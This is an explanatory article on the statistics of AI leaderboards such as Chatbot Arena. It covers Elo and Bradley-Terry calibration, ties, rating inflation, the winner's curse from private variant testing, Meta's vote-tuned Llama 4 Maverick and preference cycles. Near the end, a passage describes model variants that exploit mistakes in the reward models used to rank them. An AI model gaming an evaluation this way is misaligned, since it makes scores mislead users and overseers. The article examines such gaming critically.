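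Lopez and his co-authors sorted each league's games into ten equal bins and compared the home wins expected from betting odds with actual home wins. They found no evidence of a mismatch in any league. But on average, the odds implied more home wins than occurred in all four leagues. The excess was 2 percentage points in basketball, although some of it may be the bookmakers' margin. Still, the odds were about right both in hockey and baseball, where a typical game is close to a coin toss, and in basketball, where team strengths are more spread out. Predicted win chances can therefore be accurate even when individual results are hard to predict, as on a leaderboard full of near-ties.

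### When the curve is too steep

A rating formula uses only the gap between two ratings, whereas betting odds can reflect injuries, home advantage and anything else the public knows. The formula also assumes that a given gap means the same win chance everywhere. According to Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, Elo used the normal distribution to turn gaps into win chances, and the logistic curve replaced it later because it was easier to compute. They point out that results can show whether real win chances follow the curve.

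On the chess website Lichess, higher-rated players score somewhat less than the textbook rating formula predicts. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied games from October 2025 that passed through any of 1,661 opening positions that a strong chess program rates as even. Near equal ratings, the formula predicts that a player's expected score rises by 0.14 for each 100 points of advantage. On Lichess it rose by only 0.08 to 0.11, depending on the players' level and the time allowed. A 100-point favourite could therefore expect to score about 58% to 61% instead of 64%. Between equally rated players, White scored 51.5% in fast "blitz" games and 50.5% in slow ones.

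Lichess uses a version of Glicko instead of Elo's system, so part of the difference may come from the scale. Park dealt with the problem by fitting a new curve to about 4 million records, with the rating gap, the players' level and the time control as inputs. Its predictions closely matched results not used in the fit. A leaderboard could do the same, but the win chance implied by a 100-point lead would then depend on the setting.

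Uncertain ratings can also make a curve too steep. A player who looks 100 points better than a rival has often had some good luck, so the real gap tends to be smaller. Glicko allows for this by shrinking the gap before it calculates a win chance:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × (R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²s²/π²), with q = ln(10)/400

Here, s is the combined rating deviation of the two players. If s is 350, as it is for a newcomer against a well-measured opponent, g is 0.67 and a 100-point lead gives a 59.5% chance of winning instead of 64%. For two AI models with 1,000 votes each, g is above 0.99, so the correction barely changes the prediction. If favourites on Arena win less often than predicted, noisy ratings are unlikely to be the main reason.

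Park also found that a curve can be right on average but consistently wrong for particular positions. In opening positions that the program evaluated as even, human results typically leaned about 2 percentage points towards one side after Park allowed for ratings. When Park measured these leanings separately in two groups with no player accounts in common, a position that favoured White in one group usually did so in the other. A calibration plot of all games together would not show this pattern. Prompts may have a similar effect on AI votes.

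### Hiding votes, pairs or whole models

To test predictions on new results, an analyst leaves some data out of the calculation that produces the ratings. How much a successful test proves depends on which data the analyst leaves out.

The easiest test hides a random share of the votes. If models A and B have been compared 400 times and the analyst hides 100 of those votes, the other 300 still show how often A wins. A harder test hides every vote between A and B, so the prediction has to come from their results against other models. This checks whether a single rating per model is enough to predict results for a pair with no votes. An even harder test hides every vote involving one model. The formula then can't rate that model, so the analyst needs other information, such as test scores or the ratings of the developer's earlier models.

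Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, constructed an example that shows how different the verdicts can be. Five players have a clear true order, from A at the top to E at the bottom, and B beats C in 60% of games. However, only four pairs ever play:

| Pair | True win rate of the first player | Rate from the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 99% | 99% |
| B against D | 70% | 70% |
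| D against E | 51% | 51% |
| C against E | 99% | 99% |
| B against C (never play) | 60% | 2% |

On the chess-style scale, with E at zero, the fitted ratings are 952 for A, 799 for C, 155 for B and 7 for D. C's rating is high because C beats E by a wide margin, and E does nearly as well as D when those two play. The ratings match all four observed pairs, so any number of hidden votes from those pairs would confirm them. Yet they put C 644 points above B, although B is the better player. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for B and C were far apart.

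The example is artificial, and real votes connect AI models by many more routes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed Chatbot Arena votes that directly compared 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models. An error of 58 percentage points is very unlikely in such a dense network, but a test that hides only votes would not detect smaller errors of the same kind.

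### What to do with ties

Voters called a tie in 20.4% of the 1,374,996 votes in that dataset, which runs to September 2024. When each tie counts as half a win, the formula's percentages are expected scores rather than shares of decisive votes.

The difference grows with the rating gap. A 100-point favourite has an expected score of 64%. If a fifth of its votes are ties, it must win 67.5% of the rest to reach that score. For the pair 22 points apart, the expected upset rate falls only from 46.8% to 46.0% of decisive votes. An analyst who includes ties when fitting ratings but leaves them out of the calibration plot will wrongly conclude that favourites do better than predicted.

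Ameli and his co-authors instead compared models that predict ties directly. One of them, which the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, assumes that voters pick a winner only when one answer seems better by more than some threshold. With strengths a and b,

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + νa)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The number ν (nu) sets the threshold. If equally good models tie in 20% of votes, ν is 1.5, which corresponds to a threshold of about 70 rating points. A model with a 100-point lead should then win 54.2% of votes, lose 27.3% and tie 18.5%. A rival method, which Davidson published in 1970, makes ties fade more slowly as the gap grows and predicts 19.4% at the same lead.

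A single threshold for all models fitted the ties badly. Some pairs tied much more or less often than expected from their gap, perhaps because some models give very similar answers. Ameli and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary from pair to pair by adding parameters for each model. With 20 parameters per model, the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair fell from 103.5 to 16.8 in the data used for fitting.

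The results were less favourable when the team fitted each method to a random 90% of the data and tested it on the held-out 10%. Adding ten numbers per model roughly halved the error on ties, from 67.4 to 32.1. With twenty, the error was 66.4, because the method had started to fit noise in the training data. The plain Bradley-Terry formula, with ties counted as half wins, was hard to improve on. Adding terms for how models' results vary together cut its error from 29.7 to 17.4 on the fitted data, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on the held-out data.

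The paper does not specify whether the random tenth used as test data consisted of votes or of pairs, but it was probably pairs. The errors are measured in votes per pair and are about as large in the test data as in the fitted data. If the researchers had taken a tenth of the votes from every pair, the test data would have had far fewer votes per pair, and the errors should have been much smaller. Elsewhere the paper also treats each of the 3,455 pairs as one data point. If the tenth did consist of pairs, the result is good news for Arena, because the simple formula predicted unseen pairs about as well as more elaborate methods did.

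### Predicting the next vote

Tang and his co-authors used a slightly larger set of 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena votes to test whether the Bradley-Terry formula is true and whether it predicts well even if it is not.

To test the formula, which assumes that a single strength per model explains the results, researchers split the votes in half at random and used one half to build an extra predictor for the other. If the formula were correct, no such predictor should help. Ratings from the first half did not help, so this version of the test found no error. A predictor that could represent how particular models fare against each other did help, and an improvement that large would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring if the formula were correct. The formula also failed for chess, tennis, Scrabble and every other game in the study. However, with over a million votes, a test like this can detect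 errors too small to matter in practice.

In the more practical test, Tang and colleagues predicted each result from those before it. They compared Elo with "vector" ratings, which give each competitor several numbers and can represent favourable matchups, and with a simple record of each pair's earlier results against each other. The table gives the average log loss, which is 0.6931 for a method that always gives each side a 50% chance.

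| Game | Competitors | Results | Elo | Vector ratings | Pair records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 1,493,621 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 190,230 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 427,042 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 1,542,642 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone (types of card deck) | 27 | 62,453 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

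Elo predicted Arena's votes on AI models very slightly better than both alternatives. Its log loss of 0.6607 is what a forecaster would get by correctly giving every favourite a 63% chance of winning. Tennis and StarCraft were easier to predict, but ties make that comparison somewhat unfair to Arena, because a tied vote has a log loss of at least 0.693 whatever the forecast.

A false formula can predict better than more complicated methods because they take longer to learn. The researchers divide each method's loss into two parts: the loss it would have had with the best possible settings, chosen in hindsight, and the extra loss from having to learn those settings along the way. For 129 models, Elo needs one number per model, while keeping a separate record for every pair takes 8,256. In tennis, where most players have never met, the extra loss from learning makes pair records predict poorly.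 Hearthstone has only 27 decks and thousands of games for each, so the more complicated methods have enough data to predict well.

Arena's data are as dense as Hearthstone's, with about 23,000 votes per model, but the richer rating methods still brought no improvement. Even when chosen in hindsight, the best vector ratings fitted the votes hardly better than the best Elo ratings. This is fairly strong evidence that, averaged over all votes, knowing which two models were paired added little information beyond their separate ratings.

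The log loss comparison is weaker evidence of calibration. If every forecast were off by 2 percentage points, log loss would rise by only about 0.0008, which is less than the difference between Elo and the pair records. The test also held out individual votes rather than whole pairs of models, so most predictions were for pairs that had already been compared. The team tuned each method's settings on the same results used to score it, which may make all the methods look slightly better than they would in real use.

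### A comparison that favoured Elo

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results for Bradley-Terry. The University of Michigan team held out a random 25% of 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models and compared four ranking methods. Elo scored 0.90, Glicko 0.88 and Bradley-Terry 0.82. A Markov chain method, in which imaginary walkers keep moving from losing models towards winning ones, scored 0.77. On a smaller dataset of 11 models, each with almost the same number of comparisons, all four methods scored 0.87 or 0.88.

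These scores, which the paper calls F1 scores, measure how far the expected and actual numbers of wins overlap, not the share of votes that each method called correctly. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. A forecaster who knows nothing about the models and expects 50 wins each gets an F1 score of 0.91 for A and 0.89 for B. The average is 0.90, the same as Elo's result. An uninformed forecast scores well whenever models are closely matched, so the measure is a poor guide to calibration.

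The treatment of ties is a likelier cause of Bradley-Terry's low score than the one the paper gives. The paper reports that the method greatly overestimated GPT-4 Turbo and attributes this to the model's lopsided record of 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a correct fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data it uses, and a random quarter of the same votes should look much like the rest, so a lopsided record alone should not cause a large overestimate. If the team fitted win chances without ties and then multiplied them by a number of votes that included ties, every strong model would seem to win fewer votes than predicted.

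The researchers do not recommend Elo, because its results changed considerably with K, the setting for how far one result moves a rating. They prefer Glicko for large datasets in which some models have many more votes than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* repeats this advice. But these scores do not establish that Glicko's win chances are more accurate.

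None of the three studies held out whole models. Arena could run a similar test with votes it already has, by freezing each new model's rating after its first 1,000 votes and using it to predict the next several thousand. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points, or 3 percentage points of win rate. If the predictions were regularly off by much more than that, chance would not explain it, and the likely causes would be changes in the voters, the prompts, the opponents or the model itself.

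## Rating inflation: can scores rise without better answers?

Vicuna-13B led the first Arena leaderboard in May 2023 with 1,169 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon led the November 2026 leaderboard with 1,527. If both ratings were on the same scale, the 358-point difference would mean that Carbon would beat Vicuna in 89 of 100 votes. The actual share may be even higher, but it cannot be worked out from these two ratings, because they were calculated separately and votes determine only the differences between ratings within each calculation.

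A score can rise without better answers in three ways. The scale can drift, so that the same performance earns a higher number. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Or a developer can train a model in habits that win votes without making its answers more useful. New votes help to distinguish luck from training, because only the gain from luck shrinks as they come in.

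### Adding points to everyone

The formula for win chances uses only the differences between ratings, so adding the same number of points to every model's rating changes no prediction. For the same reason, ratings can fail to show real progress. If all models improved by the same amount at once, voters would split between them as before and the ratings would not change.

Chess federations have had to manage the level of their ratings for decades. Under Elo's rule, if both players have the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up, so the total changes only when players join or leave. A child who joins at 1,200 and improves to 1,600 takes those 400 points from opponents who have not become worse. If enough children do this, ratings fall across the whole pool.

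The International Chess Federation (FIDE) concluded that the ratings of its lower-rated players had fallen too low. In March 2024 it raised every rating below 2,000 by 40% of the distance to 2,000, and lifted the minimum from 1,000 to 1,400. A player on 1,500 went to 1,700 and a player on 1,900 went to 1,940, without playing a game. The adjustment also changed predictions, which an equal increase for everyone would not have done. It narrowed the gap between those two players from 400 points to 240, which raised the weaker player's expected score against the stronger from 9% to 20%.

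To check whether a rating still represents the same level of skill, researchers need a measure of skill other than game results. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth developed one in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). They used a strong chess program to evaluate the available moves in each position, then measured how far players of a given rating fell short of the best move. This let them estimate a rating from the moves alone. Players with the same rating in the 1970s and in the 2000s chose moves of about the same quality, so there had been little or no inflation.

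More recent chess results point to the opposite problem, in which players improve without their ratings rising. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) studies 3.9 million classical games played from March 2015 to November 2023, before FIDE's adjustment. In September 2020, the free chess program Stockfish began using a neural network and became much stronger, which gave players everywhere better analysis to prepare with. The share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% after it, while the median rating fell from 1,951 to 1,928.

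Stronger players draw more often, and players rated 2,000 after the pandemic drew as often as players rated 2,144 had before it. Draws also became about four percentage points more common when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing cannot explain the rise. The extra draws replaced wins by both White and Black, so average scores and ratings hardly changed.

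Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no record of the moves, so they could not rule out that players had simply become more willing to agree to a draw. Applying Regan and Haworth's method to the same games could test that. Go games almost never end in a draw, so in Go the results alone might have shown nothing.

### Voters who became harder to please

For most of Arena's history, voters could reject both answers, judging them against a standard rather than against each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses those rejections to test whether that standard changed over time. It analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout.

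In fourteen model pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. As far as network addresses can identify returning voters, the same people became stricter over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts did not explain the change on the available measures. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

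Rising voter standards would lower scores on a site where people rate each answer from one to five stars. They affect a pairwise leaderboard much less, because the same voter judges both answers on the same day. The remaining effect works against inflation, because the leaderboard's early code counted "both are bad" votes as ties, and extra ties make two models look closer together. If a model wins 65% of the decisive votes and ordinary ties make up 15% of all votes, a rise in "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total shrinks its lead from 74 points to 65.

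### Where Arena's numbers start

The votes don't determine the overall level of the scores, so whoever writes the code has to choose one. The early code shifted every score by the same amount so that LLaMA-13B, an old Meta model, had 800 points. The published example for *Arena-Rank*, the code that LMArena released later, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points, whereas the public leaderboard gave the same model 1,455 in 2025. The two calculations use slightly different votes and adjustments, but most of the 331-point difference must come from the choice of level.

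Anchoring the scale to one model means that errors in estimating that model's strength affect every other model's score. If LLaMA-13B is the anchor and new votes put it 10 points further behind the field, every other model gains 10 points. Fixing the average instead makes scores depend on which models are on the list. Suppose ten models average 1,000 points and an eleventh joins, 330 points below that average. All eleven scores must then rise by 30 points to bring the new average back to 1,000.

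*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) rated models by having them debate each other, with GPT-4o as the judge. When a twelfth model joined the pool, the Bradley-Terry rating of Mixtral 8×22B rose from 1,308 to 1,331 and that of Mixtral 8×7B from 1,325 to 1,349. The paper treats such changes as a weakness of Bradley-Terry compared with TrueSkill, whose scores hardly moved. But the gap between the two Mixtral models only grew from 17 points to 18, so the predicted outcome of a debate between them was almost the same.

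Arena now deals with the problem on its separate leaderboard for agents by tying scores to a set of established models from one release to the next, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

Changes in method can distort comparisons more than a shift in the overall level of scores, because they move some models relative to others. Arena's new weights in July 2025, its switch to style control as the default, and its decision to count votes from converted chats could all do this. Arena also rebuilt its data pipeline in January 2026. It reported minimal changes in the rankings but warned of larger score swings for models with few votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its other leaderboards using only votes cast on or after July 1. Anyone comparing scores from different years needs to know that the same method produced them.

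### Do scores rise by 159 points a year?

Forecasters have used Arena's ratings to track AI progress, which only works if the scale holds still. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings of leading models by release date:

expected rating = 159.42 × release date − 321,514.88

The date is in years, so early August 2025 is about 2025.6. The line rises by 159 points a year, a pace at which each year's leading model would win 71% of votes against the previous year's. Later models did not stay close to it:

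| Model | Rating on the line | Rating on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 1,375 | 1,418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,384 | 1,455 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 1,406 | 1,442 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High), autumn 2026 | about 1,600 | 1,527 |

The three models from 2025 were 36 to 71 points above the line. Their answers may have been better than the trend implied, or more persuasive, but a shift in the level of the scale would also raise all three scores. Arena changed its method that year. Carbon, more than a year later, was about 70 points below the line.

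Comparing models within a single calculation removes any shift in the overall rating level. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would score 78% against a typical model from May 2023. That corresponds to 220 points in 15 months, or 176 a year, so voters' preference for newer models did grow at close to the claimed pace in the early period.

The same check gives a different result for 2026. On the November list, Carbon was 26 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which Arena had added in April, a pace of less than 50 points a year. If another spring model still had a higher rating than Opus 4.7, the best score rose even more slowly. The figure of 159 points fits 2023 and 2024 but is far too high for 2026.

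Ratings can rise more slowly even when models are improving as fast as before. If two answers to an everyday question both satisfy the voter, the better model has little room to win more votes, even if it is far better at difficult work.

### The best of ten identical models

Drift affects the whole list, whereas selection raises the score of a particular model. Imagine that a developer enters ten identical copies of a model under ten code names. Their true rating is 1,500, and each copy collects about 1,900 votes, enough for a standard error of 8 points. Some copies will come out above 1,500 and others below. The highest of ten such measurements lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the truth:

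1.54 × 8 ≈ 12 points

If the developer publishes only that score, the model appears on the leaderboard at about 1,512. In November 2026, 12 points was nearly the gap between second and fifth place.

| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points |
| 27 | 16.0 points |
| 50 | 18.0 points |

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The excess grows slowly with the number of copies and shrinks as new votes come in. After another 1,900 votes on the chosen copy, about 6 of the 12 points remain, and after another 20,000, only one. The score is most inflated on launch day, when developers advertise it.

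Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score brings some real improvement. Suppose the true ratings of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is again 8. The highest-scoring variant will appear to be about 33 points above the average of the ten. About 29 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, which fresh votes would confirm, and fewer than 5 are luck. A large gain from private testing therefore suggests that the variants really differed.

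### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises Arena on several grounds, chiefly for private testing. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating when a Cohere model seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

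To count private models, the team collected battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all from the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so these counts are estimates. The team found no private variants from academic laboratories.

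The most heated part of the dispute was how much a developer gains from testing several variants. Based on simulations, a summary in the paper puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, but the main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. Arena objected that the original plot was unrelated to Arena's data because it used scores drawn from a bell curve with an arbitrary width. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

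Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies of a model should score about 14 points above its true rating, or slightly less because ties reduce the error. For the best of ten variants to beat their average by 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which luck would produce only if each variant had about 30 votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between variants.

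Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the live site. In the first, they entered identical copies of a model, which received the disputed scores. Those scores were within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. In the second, they entered two different versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors at those sample sizes, so the higher-scoring version probably did appeal more to voters.

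Arena regards choosing between variants as the purpose of testing: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." This is a fair defence if the variants really differ and the developer releases the one it tested, but it does not address the complaint about comparisons between companies. If two laboratories are equally good at building models, and one publishes the best of 27 variants while the other publishes its only attempt, the leaderboard will tend to favour the first.

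### The rest of the dispute

The paper's other complaints concern who knew about private testing, who received the data, and which models disappeared. Arena answered some of them and has since rewritten its rules:

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Reply by Arena in 2025 | Later policy of Arena |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured developers test many variants and withhold scores | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed | Several variants are explicitly allowed, with no fixed limit; results for unreleased models go to the developer privately |
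| Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%; 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9% | Open models accounted for 40.9%, counting those with downloadable weights | Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models |
| Some developers' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, others in no more than 3.3% | Arena showed the best models more often to improve the experience of users | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
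| 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were on the official list of retired models | Arena would mark retired models clearly | A public list records every model retired from battles |

Both sides are partly right about private testing. LMSYS (2024) did publish a policy on March 1 of that year. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests the older text was unclear on this. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

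The figures for open models conflict less than they seem to, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from 83 others that only have downloadable weights. They report that the latter received 29.7% of the data. Together, the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%. The disagreement is about which models should count as open and whether it is fair for two companies to receive as much data as 124 models from other developers.

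Retiring a model can also change the ratings of the models that stay. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four models on two kinds of task, with most early battles on one task and most later battles on the other. One model won 90% of its battles against a rival on the early task but only 20% on the later one. Retiring that rival halfway through changed the final ranking of the four models, because the rival's record then came almost entirely from the early task.

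The simulation used extreme win rates, so it shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much retirements distort Arena's. In another simulation, seven models each met only a few opponents, and the fitted order no longer matched their true strengths. Arena weights its battles, but weighting cannot replace results from battles that never took place.

### Training for the vote

Private variants give their developers data as well as scores. A company that serves its own models sees every prompt they receive, and Cohere's share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. Old prompts are useful because some of them recur. Among 197,217 short conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in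 January.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles (0%, 30% or 70%). The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version then answered the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a test that Arena's researchers built from difficult user requests. The team used GPT-4o to judge whether those answers were preferable to the ones from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

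| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the paper's much-quoted figure, which corresponds to a gain of about 204 rating points against this one opponent. Knowledge as measured by MMLU did not improve, and the researchers conclude that training on Arena data makes a model better at Arena-like tests but not better in general.

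Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, and so could not support any claim about Arena. That is a reason not to take the 204 points too literally. However, the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human rankings, so training that doubled the win rate on ArenaHard would probably have some effect on the human rankings too.

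The MMLU result is a weaker argument than it looks, because training on chat requests mostly teaches a model how to respond and shouldn't be expected to add much knowledge of law or biology. The version with 70% Arena data may well have given more helpful answers to the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, in which case part of its higher score reflected better answers. To separate useful improvement from tricks, the team would have needed people to judge the three versions on ordinary requests from outside Arena.

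### The two Mavericks

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, and advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called this statement a "pseudo-apology" for Arena having let this happen. Arena then tested the downloadable version the same way, and it ranked 32nd.

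Luck explains little of the experimental version's success, although the winner's curse is an obvious possibility given Meta's 27 private variants. Months after the launch, people were still choosing its answers nearly as often as those of the best models available. In votes that Arena released in July, LMArena's example calculation ranks it ninth, with 1,067 points (interval 1,059 to 1,075). That is 57 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that it would win about 42 of 100 votes between the two.

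The 1,417 points measured something real about the experimental version, but they should not have been attached to a product that lacked the tuning. The case also shows how much tuning can matter, since two versions of one model, under the same name, finished about 30 places apart.

Arena's rules now require a developer that wants a score on the day of an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and to make that model generally available within two weeks. Arena says it removes a model from the leaderboard if the public version differs from the tested one or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days.

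Arena also changed its rule on lucky scores. In its 2025 reply, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced that September is stricter because it applies regardless of how many models the developer tested, but the policy no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased variant before its test is complete.

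### Selling evaluations to the companies on the list

Arena sells evaluations to laboratories, which gives it a commercial reason to help developers do well with its voters. According to its *FAQ*, the service is meant to help customers improve future products. Since July 2026 Arena has also ranked models with AutoEvals, according to its *Product Changelog*. This method replaces voters with reward models, AI systems trained on past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. A laboratory with unrestricted access to such a predictor could compare thousands of variants in the time it takes to collect votes on one. The winners would include better models, but also variants that merely exploit the predictor's mistakes.

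None of this is evidence that Arena favours its customers in the rankings. In its reply to the paper, Arena said its mission is "truthful and scientific evaluation" and that the same testing policy applies to every developer. Outsiders can run Arena's public code on the votes it releases, which would reveal any favouritism in the formula. But they cannot see how many variants a company tried before settling on the one listed.

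Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish the score of every variant it tests and limit each developer to a few at a time, for example three. With all the scores public, anyone could estimate how much of a launch-day rating was likely to be luck. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

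## Transitivity: is one number per model enough?

A buyer choosing between two AI models wants to know which one people prefer, and by how much. If few voters have compared the two directly, the estimate has to come from their results against other models. This works only if preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and the margin between two models can be predicted from their margins against others. Otherwise, there is matchup dependence, meaning that the result between two particular models depends on more than their separate ratings.

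### How strict the condition is

Suppose A wins 70% of votes against B, and B wins 70% against C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A win at least half of its votes against C. ("Stochastic" means that the rule concerns win chances rather than single results.) Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's share against C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares, here 70%. The Bradley-Terry model goes further and fixes the exact figure, because under its formula the logarithms of the odds add up:

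log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3, and B beats C at the same odds, then A should beat C at odds of 49 to 9, which is 84% of votes.

| A's share against C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | holds | holds | holds |
| 75% | holds | holds | fails |
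| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

If A beats C 60% of the time, the order A, B, C still holds, but 60% is not the share the ratings predicted. The fitted ratings are again a compromise. They predict that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%, while the actual shares are 70%, 70% and 60%.

The Bradley-Terry rule can fail even when no voter has unusual preferences. If half of the voters follow the formula exactly, preferring A to B and B to C 90% of the time, and the other half choose at random, then together they prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70%, and A to C 74%. Careless voting alone has pulled the last figure 10 percentage points below what the formula predicts from the first two.

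### Rock, paper, scissors

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock-paper-scissors as the extreme case. If each option meets the others equally often, each wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for every contest, although the winner of each is certain. More games would not improve these predictions, because the equal ratings already fit each option's total wins.

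Balduzzi and colleagues also object that copies of one competitor can inflate another's Elo rating. If a second pair of scissors is added to rock-paper-scissors, rock wins two of its three matchups. Its fitted rating rises to 92 points above scissors and 183 above paper, which implies a 74% chance of beating paper, although rock always loses to paper. Arena's list includes many versions of the same model families, so a model that does unusually well against one large family could gain in the same way. Arena's weighting by how often pairs meet does not prevent this, since each version counts as a separate model. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging instead, which makes identical copies share a single weight, so adding more of them does not affect the ratings.

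### How consistent voters produce a cycle

A cycle can appear in the combined votes even if every voter has a perfectly consistent order of preference. In this invented example, three groups rank the same three models:

| Group | Share of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 40% | A, B, C |
| Students | 35% | B, C, A |
| Novelists | 25% | C, A, B |

Programmers and novelists prefer model A to model B, so A wins 65% of the votes on that pair. B wins 75% of its votes against C, and C wins 60% of its votes against A. If each pair received the same number of votes, the fitted ratings would put B first because it has the most wins in total, even though A beats it easily.

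The French philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they are common when the options are nearly equal, as *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes. With these three preference orders, a cycle appears whenever no group has a majority. If programmers became 55% of voters, A would beat both rivals and the cycle would disappear, even though the models had not changed.

Differences between prompts can have the same effect, even with a single voter who scores every answer on a fixed scale. Suppose A's answers are worth 2, 4 or 9 points depending on the prompt and luck, B's are worth 1, 6 or 8, and C's are worth 3, 5 or 7. All three models average 5 points. If each model's three scores are equally likely and independent of its opponent's, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five of the nine combinations.

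### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues split any set of results into a transitive part, which ratings can represent, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. The method first converts each win rate into the rating gap that would produce it. A competitor's rating is its average gap over everyone in the pool, counting a gap of zero against itself. The differences between these ratings make up the transitive part, and whatever remains is cyclic. The 70%, 70% and 60% results split like this, in rating points:

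| Pair | Gap implied by the votes | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 147.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| B over C | 147.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| C over A | −70.4 | −145.1 | 74.7 |

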